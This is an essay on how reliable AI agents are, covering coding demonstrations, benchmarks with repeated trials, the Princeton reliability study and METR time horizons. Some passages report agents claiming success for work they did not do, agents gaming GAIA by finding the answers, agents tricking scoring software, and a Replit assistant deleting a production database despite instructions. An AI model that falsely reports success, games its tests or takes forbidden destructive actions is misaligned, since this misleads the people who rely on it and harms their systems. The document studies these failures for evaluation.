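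Cursor then repaired the build and added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison got the browser running and found pages readable and mostly correct, with obvious glitches. He interviewed Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, for *FastRender* (2026). Lin said he had let agents save code with errors because making every change build cleanly would have slowed all the other agents down. At its peak the system ran about 2,000 agents. Lin saw the browser as an experiment in coordinating agents and had no plans to turn it into a finished product.

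The agents had produced a program that could show simple pages, but outsiders couldn't run it at the time of the announcement. The million lines of code were also a poor measure of the achievement. Later that month, embedding-shapes built a small browser with one agent in about three days, using about 20,000 lines and no outside libraries (*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). Like Cursor's browser, it could do less than a commercial one.

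The browser has held up better as evidence of future capabilities than its first reviews suggested. At the start of January, Willison had predicted that someone would build a browser mainly with AI by 2029. Within weeks he was wondering whether that date was three years too late. But his prediction was only about whether such a browser could be built at all, and building one that people could rely on for banking would be much harder.

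### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions for a processor. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had agents write a C compiler and described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026). He gave more detail than Cursor did about the cost and the remaining faults.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's C compiler |
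|---|---|---|
| Agents at once | hundreds, about 2,000 at peak | 16 |
| Duration | close to a week | two weeks |
| Cost | not given in dollars | just under $20,000 |
| Lines of code | over 1 million | about 100,000 |
| Main human preparation | division of roles, copies of web standards | tests, build scripts, comparison with an existing compiler |

The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked without internet access over nearly 2,000 sessions. Their compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried and could compile the game Doom.

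Carlini also listed what the compiler couldn't do. It relied on GCC, the standard free compiler, for a small piece of code that Linux needs to start on ordinary PCs. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still faulty, so he used GCC's versions in the demonstration video. It couldn't build every project, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

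Outsiders quickly found some of the same faults. The first problem reported on the project's page was that the compiler failed on "Hello world", the traditional first program for beginners, because on some computers it couldn't find the standard files that C programs include. A more thorough test, *CCC vs GCC* (Harshanu, 2026), found that the compiler compiled every C file in the Linux kernel without an error, but its linker then failed with about 40,000 unresolved references. The compiler also built the database program SQLite, which gave correct answers but took more than two hours to run a set of queries. The same queries took about ten seconds when GCC compiled SQLite without optimization. The slowdown varied a lot between queries.

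Carlini's disclosures were accurate, but readers couldn't have guessed from them how slow the programs would be. In February 2026, a team of agents could write a mostly correct compiler after an expert had prepared the work, but nobody had a reason to use it instead of GCC. That was still far beyond what Devin could do in 2024. It was also new for Anthropic's models. According to Carlini, Opus 4.5 could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

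### Why a large project is one trial

The compiler shows that agents can keep making progress on a 100,000-line project for two weeks. But its two thousand sessions give a forecaster only one result for estimating how often such projects succeed, because they all worked on the same code and each one depended on what earlier sessions had left behind.

The number of steps doesn't show how reliable each step was, either. If all 2,000 sessions had needed to succeed, and failures were independent, an even chance of finishing would have required a failure rate of at most about 1 in 2,900 per session. Carlini's agents didn't need to be nearly that reliable, because tests exposed many of their mistakes and later sessions could fix them. An agent that fails a third of its sessions may still finish a project like this, given enough time and a good way to detect failures.

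To estimate a success rate, Anthropic would have to repeat the project from scratch several times and count how many of the compilers worked. Ten runs would cost about $200,000. They would measure consistency on this one project, but Anthropic would need to try other projects to learn whether the agents could also write, for example, a payroll system. This is why researchers use many separate tasks to estimate time horizons, the lengths of tasks that agents can complete at a given success rate.

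A company can also choose which of its projects to announce. Lin listed the number of changes and lines of code for other projects, including a Windows 7 emulator and a spreadsheet program, but didn't say how well they worked. Carlini's account of the earlier models is more helpful because it includes failures at the same task.

A single success is still strong evidence that something has changed when the previous success rate was practically zero. Judging by its record on much smaller tasks, the Devin of 2024 could not have produced a compiler that builds Linux, however many times it tried. But one success doesn't show whether the new rate is 10% or 90%.

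### How tests and existing programs help

A C compiler is an unusually good project for agents. C has a detailed standard, programmers have spent decades writing tests for it, and GCC can show the correct behavior of almost any program. Carlini wrote that the check on the agents' work had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise they would solve the wrong problem. He spent much of his effort finding test suites, writing build scripts and adding tests when he noticed new kinds of mistakes.

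The comparison with GCC became essential when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then each agent could work on a different failing test. The kernel was one enormous task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to be in that selection. This let different agents look for different bugs at the same time, but it works only if a correct compiler already exists.

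Cognition measured the effect of tests in 2024. When it gave Devin the final tests along with the problem description, Devin solved 23% of 100 sampled problems, compared with 13.86% without them. The difference is barely statistically significant, and part of it comes from problems that can't be solved without the tests, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message. But the tests also helped Devin find bugs. In one case it added a line to print what the program was doing, ran the test and used the output to find the right fix.

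Ordinary software work rarely comes with such checks. A company that wants a new feature usually doesn't have a program that already contains it, and its tests cover only what the existing code does. The person who asks for the feature may not have decided what should happen in unusual cases. The browser falls in between, since web standards are detailed but judging whether a page looks right is harder than checking whether a program gives the correct output. That may be one reason the compiler did better in outside testing, although the projects also used different models and methods.

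Factoring an RSA number is even easier to check than writing a compiler, because the check is perfect and takes only a moment. Machine-checked mathematical proofs have the same advantage. Forecasters should expect the most impressive demonstrations to come from tasks like these, and should be cautious about generalizing from them to work that lacks a reliable check.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

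The FrontierCode benchmark tries to measure more ordinary work. More than 20 open-source maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide which changes to merge into it, built tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task, according to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover whether the change works and stays within scope, the quality of the tests and the style of the code.

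Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, made the tasks larger and the standards stricter. It contrasts its tasks with one from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent must write a much faster version of part of an existing program for analyzing networks. The instructions for that task list the required behavior in detail, and a hidden checker compares the results with the original program's. FrontierCode's requests are less complete, so the agent has to work out the rest from the surrounding code. For instance, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, a good solution fixes both. Devin made a similar incomplete change in 2024, when it updated most of the datasets but missed two.

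Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported the highest result so far, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is an average across its solutions, not the share of them that a maintainer would merge. A solution that breaks any of the essential criteria gets zero, and one that meets them all gets a grade for its overall quality. Since no grade can exceed 100%, at least 49.1% of the solutions must have met all the essential criteria. The published score doesn't give the exact share.

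The standard may also be stricter than real maintainers' own. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers found rare cases that the original had missed. Human programmers would lose points on such a test too. On the other hand, the tasks come from well-organized open-source projects whose maintainers defined good work, and the code inside many companies is messier.

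Cognition sells a coding agent and trains a coding model, SWE-2, so it has an interest in the benchmark's results, but they don't look like an attempt to flatter its product.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

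When Cognition launched SWE-2 in September, it emphasized the model's score of 50.0% on the older version, which was within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. On the new version seven weeks later, SWE-2 scored less than half as much, while Opus 5.5 lost only 9 points. Cognition's launch post, *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), had already shown a much wider gap on Terminal-Bench 4, where SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%.

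The new version also separates the models more clearly. The eight models Cognition compared scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on version 1.1 and between 17.7% and 45.5% on version 2.0. Models with similar scores on an easier benchmark can differ widely on harder work, which matters to anyone who uses a launch-day score to decide how much supervision an agent needs. In November, nine months after a team of agents had written a compiler, even the best model could lose about half the available points on a single request from a maintainer.

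## Repeated trials of customer-service and computer-use agents

Repeated trials are the most direct test of whether an agent that succeeded in a demonstration would succeed again. Researchers are unlikely to repeat a project as long as building a C compiler ten times, but customer-service requests and everyday computer tasks are short enough that they can give an agent the same task ten or twenty times and count the failures.

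### Booking a flight in τ-bench

*τ-bench*, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, tests agents on customer service for an airline or an online shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes a typical airline request, in which a customer wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy and after 11 a.m., with three checked bags and no insurance. A language model plays the customer and answers the agent's questions. The agent has tools for searching flights and for reading or changing customer records, and must follow a written policy on matters such as fees and refunds.

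To succeed, the agent must identify the customer, search for flights, rule out the early ones, apply the baggage rules, get the customer's approval and enter the reservation. Software then compares the airline's database with the state a correct booking would have produced. If the two differ, the agent fails, however well the conversation went. An agent that books the right flight but records the wrong number of bags scores zero, just like one that books nothing. For the next trial, the software restores the database and the conversation starts again, often in slightly different words.

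In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, the best model they tested, succeeded in about 61% of single trials on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its average chance of succeeding in all eight trials of the same shop task (pass^8) was below 25%.

The airline scores were less trustworthy than they looked, because 24 of the 50 tasks contained errors, as Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025. Princeton's *Benchmark*, a web page about the original set, lists incorrect answer keys, policy contradictions and ambiguous descriptions among the problems. An agent that handles such a task correctly can still be marked wrong every time. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the 24 faulty tasks, accuracy rose for all the models they compared. The models' confidence in their own work also looked more justified, because the faulty answer keys had made some correct agents seem overconfident.

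Scores have risen a lot since 2024. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, succeeds in 79.5% of trials on the 26 remaining tasks. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to firms that host AI models, runs the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark by Yao and colleagues. The best score there on November 20, 2026 was 80.0%, by the older GPT-5.1. Current models can probably do better, since OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare hosting firms. Both figures average single trials and don't measure repeated success.

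### When an agent reports work it hasn't done

A video of a customer-service agent usually shows the conversation but not the database. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a failure this can hide. A hotel guest asks for a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent takes the booking reference, checks the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the booking still has no special requests, and the guest finds out at check-in. Anyone who watched only the conversation would count it as a success.

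Microsoft's ThinkingBox software is meant to catch such failures, and it grades agents mainly by the records they leave behind. To pass the quiet-room task, an agent has to add the preference to the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution, in either order. A separate model checks whether the agent told the guest that the room was subject to availability, since an agent could say this in many ways. The simulated guest gives the booking reference and the exact preference only when asked.

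The accompanying benchmark has 507 such tasks from five fictional organizations: a shop, a travel company, a car insurer, an online bank and a consulting firm. Microsoft ran each model 20 times on every task. GPT-5.4 had the highest average success rate, 65.4%. It succeeded all 20 times on 128 tasks (25.3%), failed every time on 45 and had mixed results on the other 334. Because it succeeded at least once on 462 tasks (91.1%), Microsoft could have filmed a successful demo of each of them.

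Two weaker models had nearly the same average success rate, 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.7% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi succeeded at least once on 84% of the tasks and Claude on 70%, so Kimi's makers would have had successful runs on more tasks to show. But Claude succeeded all 20 times on 13.8% of the tasks, and Kimi on only 3.2%.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), the research paper on ThinkingBox, adds newer models. Some are far more consistent than GPT-5.4, though their averages are no better or only slightly better.

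| Model | Average success on one trial | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra has a lower average than GPT-5.4 but succeeds in all 20 trials on nearly twice as many tasks. OpenAI's models had therefore become much better for a company that wants to hand over particular jobs completely, although a forecaster who looked only at averages would have concluded that they had become worse at this work. (Twenty successes in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14% on that task.) Consistency did not improve everywhere. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, which would make for excellent demonstrations, but it succeeded all 20 times on only 11%.

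Which task a demo shows matters as much as which attempt it shows. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of its trials for the shop but only 8% for the car insurer. Claude Opus 5 ranged from 81% for the shop to 50% for the travel company. Most models did best in the shop, and Li and colleagues suggest this may be because standard online commerce is more familiar to them. Even an unedited demo of an agent handling a return would have been a poor guide to its performance on insurance claims.

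It's hard to say how often agents falsely report success. Microsoft sorted failed runs by their main fault, but an agent can falsely report success after any kind of fault, and Microsoft didn't count how often that happened. In its first comparison, an average of 77.5% of failures followed a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. In another 12.1%, the agent changed a record incorrectly, and in 2.5% it never attempted the necessary change. The main fault in the remaining 7.9% was an incomplete, contradictory or premature reply.

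The later results suggest that wrong changes to the database have become rarer. OpenAI's older o3-pro failed 81% of its trials, and a wrong change was the main fault in 28% of those failures, or about 22% of all its trials. For GPT-6 Astra, the share of all trials is less than 1%. However, 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures are classed as tool errors, which include runs where an agent carried on as if a failed action had worked, so false reports may still be common among them. The simulated customers are cooperative and never change their minds, so real customers would probably cause more trouble.

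### Why computer-use agents fail at tasks they have already done

Some agents operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in web browsers, office programs and other desktop software. The best agents now complete more of these tasks than the human comparison group did. Agent S3, running GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten runs on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. On another 42%, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with the same instructions.

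The researchers examined three possible causes: randomness in execution, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run. They tried to remove each one and measured the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs.

Removing randomness did not reliably raise scores. The researchers set the temperature of three smaller open models to zero and used software that stops a server's batching of requests from affecting the output. This raised the three-run score from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen. Making each agent follow one fixed plan, written before its first attempt, undid most of Qwen's loss but gave little further benefit. All three models still completed noticeably fewer tasks in all three runs than in an average run. The researchers think that an agent needs some freedom to adapt, because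 small differences on the computer can disrupt a rigid one.

Such differences matter for large models too. When the researchers changed the desktop's appearance in ways irrelevant to the task, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's score fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi K2.5's hardly changed.

Rewriting the instructions to spell out what the test would check helped much more. Without that detail, an agent asked for a copy of a document might reasonably choose one format on one run and a different format on the next, and the test may accept only one of them. In a separate experiment, the researchers let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either telling them only that they had failed or giving them an explanation from a simulated user.

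| Share of tasks completed in all three runs | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |
| Up to five retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Up to five retries, with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

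GPT-5 and Claude did slightly better in one attempt with clear instructions than in several attempts without them. Some of their apparent unreliability therefore comes from a disagreement about what the user wanted. But clarification probably can't improve results much more than this, because both the rewritten instructions and the simulated user's explanations drew on the test's own grading criteria. A real user may not have decided exactly what counts as success, and may not notice that the agent has failed.

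Giving agents plans based on earlier runs had mixed results. The researchers collected several runs of a task, identified what had worked and what had failed, and gave the agent a plan for its next attempt. After two rounds, GPT-5 had improved by 7.5 points beyond what clearer instructions achieved, and Kimi by about 4. Claude did worse after the first round and ended about where it had started. The researchers suspect that the feedback on Claude's runs was incomplete because Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code, whose effects don't always appear on the screen.

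A company preparing a demonstration can apply several of these remedies without improving the agent. It can reword the request until the agent understands it, keep the plan that worked in rehearsal, and film on the same tidy desktop. The agent might then complete the filmed task nearly every time and still fail when a customer words the same request differently and the screen looks different.

### Four dimensions of reliability

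Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University wanted a broader measure than repeated success. They studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants and other dangerous machinery, and found four recurring concerns.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | gets the same result in the same way and at a similar cost | five runs of each task |
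| Robustness | keeps working when conditions change slightly | reworded requests, simulated faults, altered data formats |
| Predictability | knows when it is likely to be wrong | the agent's rating of its own confidence |
| Safety | does little harm when it fails | a language model's review of each run for broken rules |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 sound airline tasks and on GAIA. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files or run code, and people answer more than 90% of them correctly. Normal Tech's *New Paper*, their account of an earlier version of the study, reports about 500 benchmark runs.

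The robustness tests compare an agent's success rate under changed conditions with its normal rate. In some tests, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, imitating users who make typos, abbreviate and leave out words. Other tests altered the format of the data. A flight's departure time might change from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and the software would rename database fields to match a different convention. An agent that understands the content should cope with all these changes.

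To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after every task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Good calibration means an agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80. Discrimination means it rates its successes higher than its failures. An agent that rates every task at 80 and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its ratings won't help anyone decide which results to check.

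Safety depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are. The study mentions an AI assistant from Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. An agent that sometimes misfiles a document may have the same average success rate, but no company would consider the two equally safe.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because a rare disaster could disappear in an average. Consistency is itself the average of three parts: outcomes, actions and costs. Getting the same result each time therefore counts for only a ninth of the overall score. A buyer who doesn't care in what order an agent looks up flights and customer records might ignore the part about actions, and the researchers agree that users can reweight or drop parts that don't suit their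 purpose. In a brainstorming tool, for example, variety is an advantage.

### Calculating outcome consistency

For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed.

| Successes in five runs | p | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
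| 5 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 |

An agent that fails every run of every task gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1. One that succeeds in four of five runs on every task gets 0.36, although it is more useful. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish current results, the least accurate of the 15 agents succeeds only 16.7% of the time but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. The researchers deliberately score consistent failure as highly as consistent success, because tasks that always fail are easier to manage than unpredictable ones.

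The study's first version, a preprint, made agents look less consistent than they were. The researchers used an estimate of variance that was slightly too large for pass-or-fail results, so their formula gave a negative number for every task with mixed results, and the software replaced it with zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs on a task scored 0 instead of 0.36. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning corrects the mistake, so its consistency figures are the better ones to use.

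The corrected formula has a smaller bias in the other direction. An agent with an even chance of success should score 0, but its expected score over five runs is 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and the agent will sometimes succeed or fail in nearly all of them by luck. According to the tracker, the score describes the runs the researchers observed and isn't an estimate of what would happen in others.

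### What the Princeton study found

Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues think τ-bench's airline tasks make reliable behavior easier because the agent has a limited set of tools and a predictable database. On GAIA, an agent may end up anywhere on the web, and a small difference in its first search can grow with every step.

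GAIA was also easy to cheat on. Some agents went to websites that host copies of the questions and answers, and the folder that agents could read contained a file with the correct answer. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version. They also found that agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a piece of software was missing. Those repeated failures would have counted as perfect outcome consistency.

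Outcome consistency remains low, ranging from 0.55 to 0.87 across both benchmarks for the 15 agents. The agents mostly choose the same kinds of actions from run to run but take them in different orders, and their computing use varies widely on GAIA. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

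The agents coped very well with simulated faults, and eight of the 15, including the least accurate, did at least as well with faults as without them. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the agents would rarely have seen the faults. The software triggered a fault in 20% of an agent's tool calls. According to the code outline in the paper, it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent would see a failure only if all three retries failed, or in about 2% of calls. In *Claw-Eval*, by contrast, injected faults made agents much less reliable.

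Rewording the requests caused more trouble. On the tracker, agents keep between 76% and 96% of their normal accuracy when given the sloppier versions. The effect is larger on GAIA than on the airline tasks, probably because an airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions. Recent models have improved a little. This result matters for demos because the maker nearly always writes the request.

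Calibration has improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, and random guessing would score 0.5. Its owner could estimate roughly how many of its results were wrong but would have almost no way to tell which ones they were.

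The newest models also break fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench is a wrong charge or refund. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its runs, with an average severity of 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. The 6.4% represents only a handful of runs, and GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

### Reliability without accuracy

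The researchers designed their consistency measures to be independent of accuracy, so the measures barely reflect the kind of progress customers would notice most. If an agent goes from always failing a task to always succeeding, its outcome consistency for that task stays at 1.

Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how much this matters. Their scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the task counts are calculated from those scores.

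| 26 airline tasks | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Tasks that always succeeded | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks that always failed | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

(The two averages match 47 and 62 successes in 78 runs, so Princeton seems to have used three runs per task for these models instead of five. With three runs, a task with mixed results scores one ninth, and the consistency scores then imply six such tasks for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5.)

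Outcome consistency rose by only 0.03, but the share of tasks the agent completed every time rose from about half to about 70%. For an airline, that would be a large gain in reliability. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were only 26 tasks, but the example shows that the line on Princeton's chart can stay flat while the amount of work an agent can do unsupervised increases rapidly.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that accuracy alone would hide whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time or at different ones. They also call their way of separating reliability from capability one of several possible approaches. The first point is a good reason to measure consistency, but it doesn't make the overall score a good basis for forecasts. For predicting when agents can work alone, pass^k is a better guide because it rises when an agent becomes either more accurate or more consistent.

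The overall score also depends partly on accuracy. Its predictability component is a Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result. GPT-5.5 scores 0.844 on the airline tasks, but it would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence, its average success rate, on every task. GPT-5.2 would have scored only 0.761 by reporting its own average, because it succeeds less often. Its actual score was 0.695. Part of the gain in predictability therefore comes from higher accuracy.

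Comparing the two trends also requires care because accuracy had more room to rise than reliability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Robustness, one component of reliability, is at least 0.84 for every agent, so it could not have risen much.

### Two benchmarks and one scaffold for each

The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, and a different one might have given other results. They plan to test scaffolds that people use at work, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

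In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 284 tasks that involved answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganizing programs. They ran the leading models both in each developer's own scaffold and in a minimal scaffold with only a command line.

| | Average success | Three successes in three trials |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 43.5% | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.4 in the minimal scaffold | 38.0% | 28.9% |
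| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 41.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the minimal scaffold | 38.9% | 27.1% |

The gap between occasional and repeated success is therefore not unique to Princeton's scaffolds. Codex raised GPT-5.4's average by 5.5 points but hardly changed the share of tasks the model completed every time. The gain is small enough that chance may explain part of it, but a better scaffold evidently doesn't always make an agent more consistent.

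The claim that newer models are hardly more consistent than older ones has less support outside the Princeton study. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which the study doesn't include, succeeded in all 20 trials on almost twice as many ThinkingBox tasks as GPT-5.4 did. Those are structured business tasks, like those in τ-bench, so the results don't contradict the lack of progress on GAIA. But they suggest that forecasters shouldn't assume consistency will keep improving as slowly as it did up to mid-2026.

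The Princeton study may also overstate how consistent agents are in practice, because the researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, to limit random variation. Companies that use a higher temperature to get better results may see less consistency.

### Whether higher accuracy would be enough

An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, so separate measures of reliability might become unnecessary once agents are accurate enough. This is partly true, because high accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. If an agent's average success rate is p, its outcome consistency is at least (2p − 1)², the value it has when it is equally likely to succeed at every task. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, which allows almost any level of consistency, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%.

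Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for perfect agents but consider it irrelevant in practice. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep replacing mastered tasks with harder ones. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but isn't acceptable working on its own.

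The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company that wants to automate one particular job. A new benchmark doesn't make an airline's refund requests any harder. If accuracy on those requests keeps rising, consistency must rise too, and GPT-5.5's results suggest this is already happening on simple airline tasks.

Robustness is a better reason to keep measuring. An agent could succeed on 99% of a benchmark's requests and still do much worse when customers phrase them differently. More trials with the original wording would not reveal that drop.

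## METR's time horizons at 50%, 80% and higher success rates

Most airline requests and desktop tasks take a person minutes. Forecasts usually concern longer work, and many rely on time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. Time horizons are much better evidence than a demonstration because METR chooses the tasks, runs each one several times and counts the failures. But few employers would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time, so a forecaster needs to know how much shorter the horizon is at higher success rates.

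### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for errors.

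METR then gives the AI model a scaffold and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring software, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t to complete. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length reduces the odds of success by the same proportion. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which p equals 50% and 80%.

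METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. On a curve through those two points, the odds of success drop by 43% each time task length doubles, so GPT-5 would have a 36% chance of completing a task of about four and a half hours.

### What a horizon does not measure

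METR explains that its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. People often misread a 16-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work by itself for 16 hours. A long run doesn't prove a long horizon either. Anthropic's agents worked on their C compiler for two weeks, but we can't infer from that how long a human would have needed. METR also wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

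The human times are for skilled people who are new to the project, such as contractors or recent hires. An employee who knows the code would often be faster, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what that employee does in a day.

The tasks are also cleaner than most work, with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on messier tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring, much as code can pass a project's tests without satisfying its maintainers. METR expects time horizons outside software to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

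### From 16 hours to a work week

In January 2026, METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The new task set soon became too easy for the best models as well. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the model to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent can't do, and it had almost run out of them. The problem had already appeared in February with Claude Opus 4.6, when METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reported.

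METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the two ends of the interval for Mythos Preview are almost ten months of progress apart.

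Kwa and colleagues found that earlier models' 80% horizons were about a fifth of their 50% horizons. If that ratio still holds and the 50% horizon is now a 40-hour work week, the 80% horizon is around 8 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the ratio has varied a lot between models.

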